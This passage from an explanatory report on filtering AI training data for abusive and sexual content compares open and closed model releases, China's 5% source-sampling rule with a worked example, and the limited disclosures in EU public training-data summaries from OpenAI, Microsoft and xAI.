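far below the threshold of 0.5, although a tenth of the page is abusive.

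OpenAI kept GPT-4 on its own servers, where it could monitor use and add guardrails. Meta published Llama 2's weights, including those of the base models, with a warning to deploy them only after significant safety tuning, but it could not make everyone comply. Despite having less control, Meta did not filter its training data more strictly than OpenAI. It could not predict what others would build, and some of them would need a model that understood abuse. Meta's choice would have meant more work and more risk for a company like Latitude, but it was probably better for a team building a tool to detect threats against women.

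### China's 5% rule

China sets a numerical limit in its current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public and supports the registration and testing of those services. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, questions how enforceable its stricter parts are.

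A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. Before collecting data from a source, the developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must check another sample, and may not train on the source if the share of such content exceeds 5% this time. People, keyword searches or classifiers can do the checking.

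"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of risk. One is the *promotion* of violence, obscenity or pornography, so a judgment or news report that describes a rape should not count. Others include gender discrimination, violations of privacy, subversion of state power and harm to the national image. In its note on a draft of the companion standard for training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET points out that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A news site that reported sexual abuse by officials might therefore fail the test for political reasons.

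Suppose that a developer checks 1,000 pages from each of two invented sources, and that the samples reflect the whole.

| | Legal news site | Discussion forum |
|---|---|---|
| Total pages | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful pages in the sample | 30 (3%) | 80 (8%) |
| Result | Passes the first check | Fails |
| Harmful pages in the whole source | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Other pages in the whole source | 970,000 | 92,000 |

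The developer can collect the news site and, if the second check also finds 5% or less, train on it after filtering. It has to leave out the whole forum, including any section where survivors advise one another. The rule limits the share of harmful pages rather than their number, so it allows the news site even though that site has nearly four times as many harmful pages as the forum. If a supplier sold both sources as one dataset, the share would be 38,000 out of 1,100,000, or about 3.5%, and the forum would pass the first check too.

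The standard does not set a sample size for these checks, and small samples are unreliable. If 6% of a source is harmful, a random sample of 100 pages will contain five or fewer harmful ones about 44% of the time, so the source will wrongly pass. With 1,000 pages the chance of this is about 10%, and with 4,000 it is below 1%.

A site like Literotica would almost certainly exceed the limit. Common Crawl would pass if sexual content were the only concern, since Microsoft's TTP classifier labelled 2.2% of its pages toxic and sexual. The result for court records is less certain when the check relies on keywords. In Wuhrmann and colleagues' word search, at most about 4% of the Swiss criminal rulings had a long paragraph with a listed term, which is just under the limit. An archive devoted to sexual offences would be far over it.

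After the source check, the developer must filter all the data. An appendix describes how to test the result. Assessors check by hand at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images. At least 96% must be acceptable, so a sample of 4,000 can pass with up to 160 harmful items. Assessors also run software over at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

The standard also addresses excessive refusal. A model must refuse obviously extreme requests and attempts to obtain illegal content, but answer everything else. Its developer must test it on at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The second set must include questions about gender and health, but the standard does not mention sexual violence.

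### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on removing illegal content, because a model might reproduce such content and spread it on a large scale. The section covers only illegal content. Developers don't have to report how they treated lawful pornography or violent fiction, or the exact mix of their data.

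OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a public summary can reveal about what a developer excludes. OpenAI trained the model on more than ten trillion tokens of text, which it describes as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers, and it gives no policy on lawful sexual or violent text. Its description would fit a safety filter that removed 0.1% of ten trillion tokens (10 billion) or one that removed 5% (500 billion). OpenAI lists legal and government resources among the main kinds of website it crawled, so it probably collected many court judgments, but nobody outside the company can tell how many remained after filtering.

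Other companies' summaries have similar gaps. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, found 39 summaries and gave most of them a C for transparency in AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It reported that another 20 models lacked a summary. Microsoft, like OpenAI, wrote only that it "may" use certain measures against illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse material. The review came out on 7 August, five days before xAI issued a second version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), so the criticism applies only to the first. The missing statement doesn't prove that xAI took no measures.

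Open projects are easier to judge. Maini and colleagues explained how they scored documents for risk and what they did with those at each level. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes a published blocklist of 4.6 million web addresses for spam and adult content and one of 13 million unsafe domains, and warns that such lists may exclude a lot of other data. Researchers can look up a crisis centre's website in a published list and search an open dataset such as FineWeb for the pages that remain, but they can't do either for GPT-6 Astra.

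OpenAI discloses much more about its model's behaviour than about its data filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which names only personal information. It says post-training taught the model stricter limits on sexual content and graphic violence for users it knows or believes to be under 18. It reports better results than the previous model on difficult tests of both, and fewer refusals of harmless requests. This suggests that OpenAI still relies mainly on post-training to match answers to their audience. The card doesn't show how much sexual text OpenAI removed beforehand, or whether the model would have behaved differently with that text left in.
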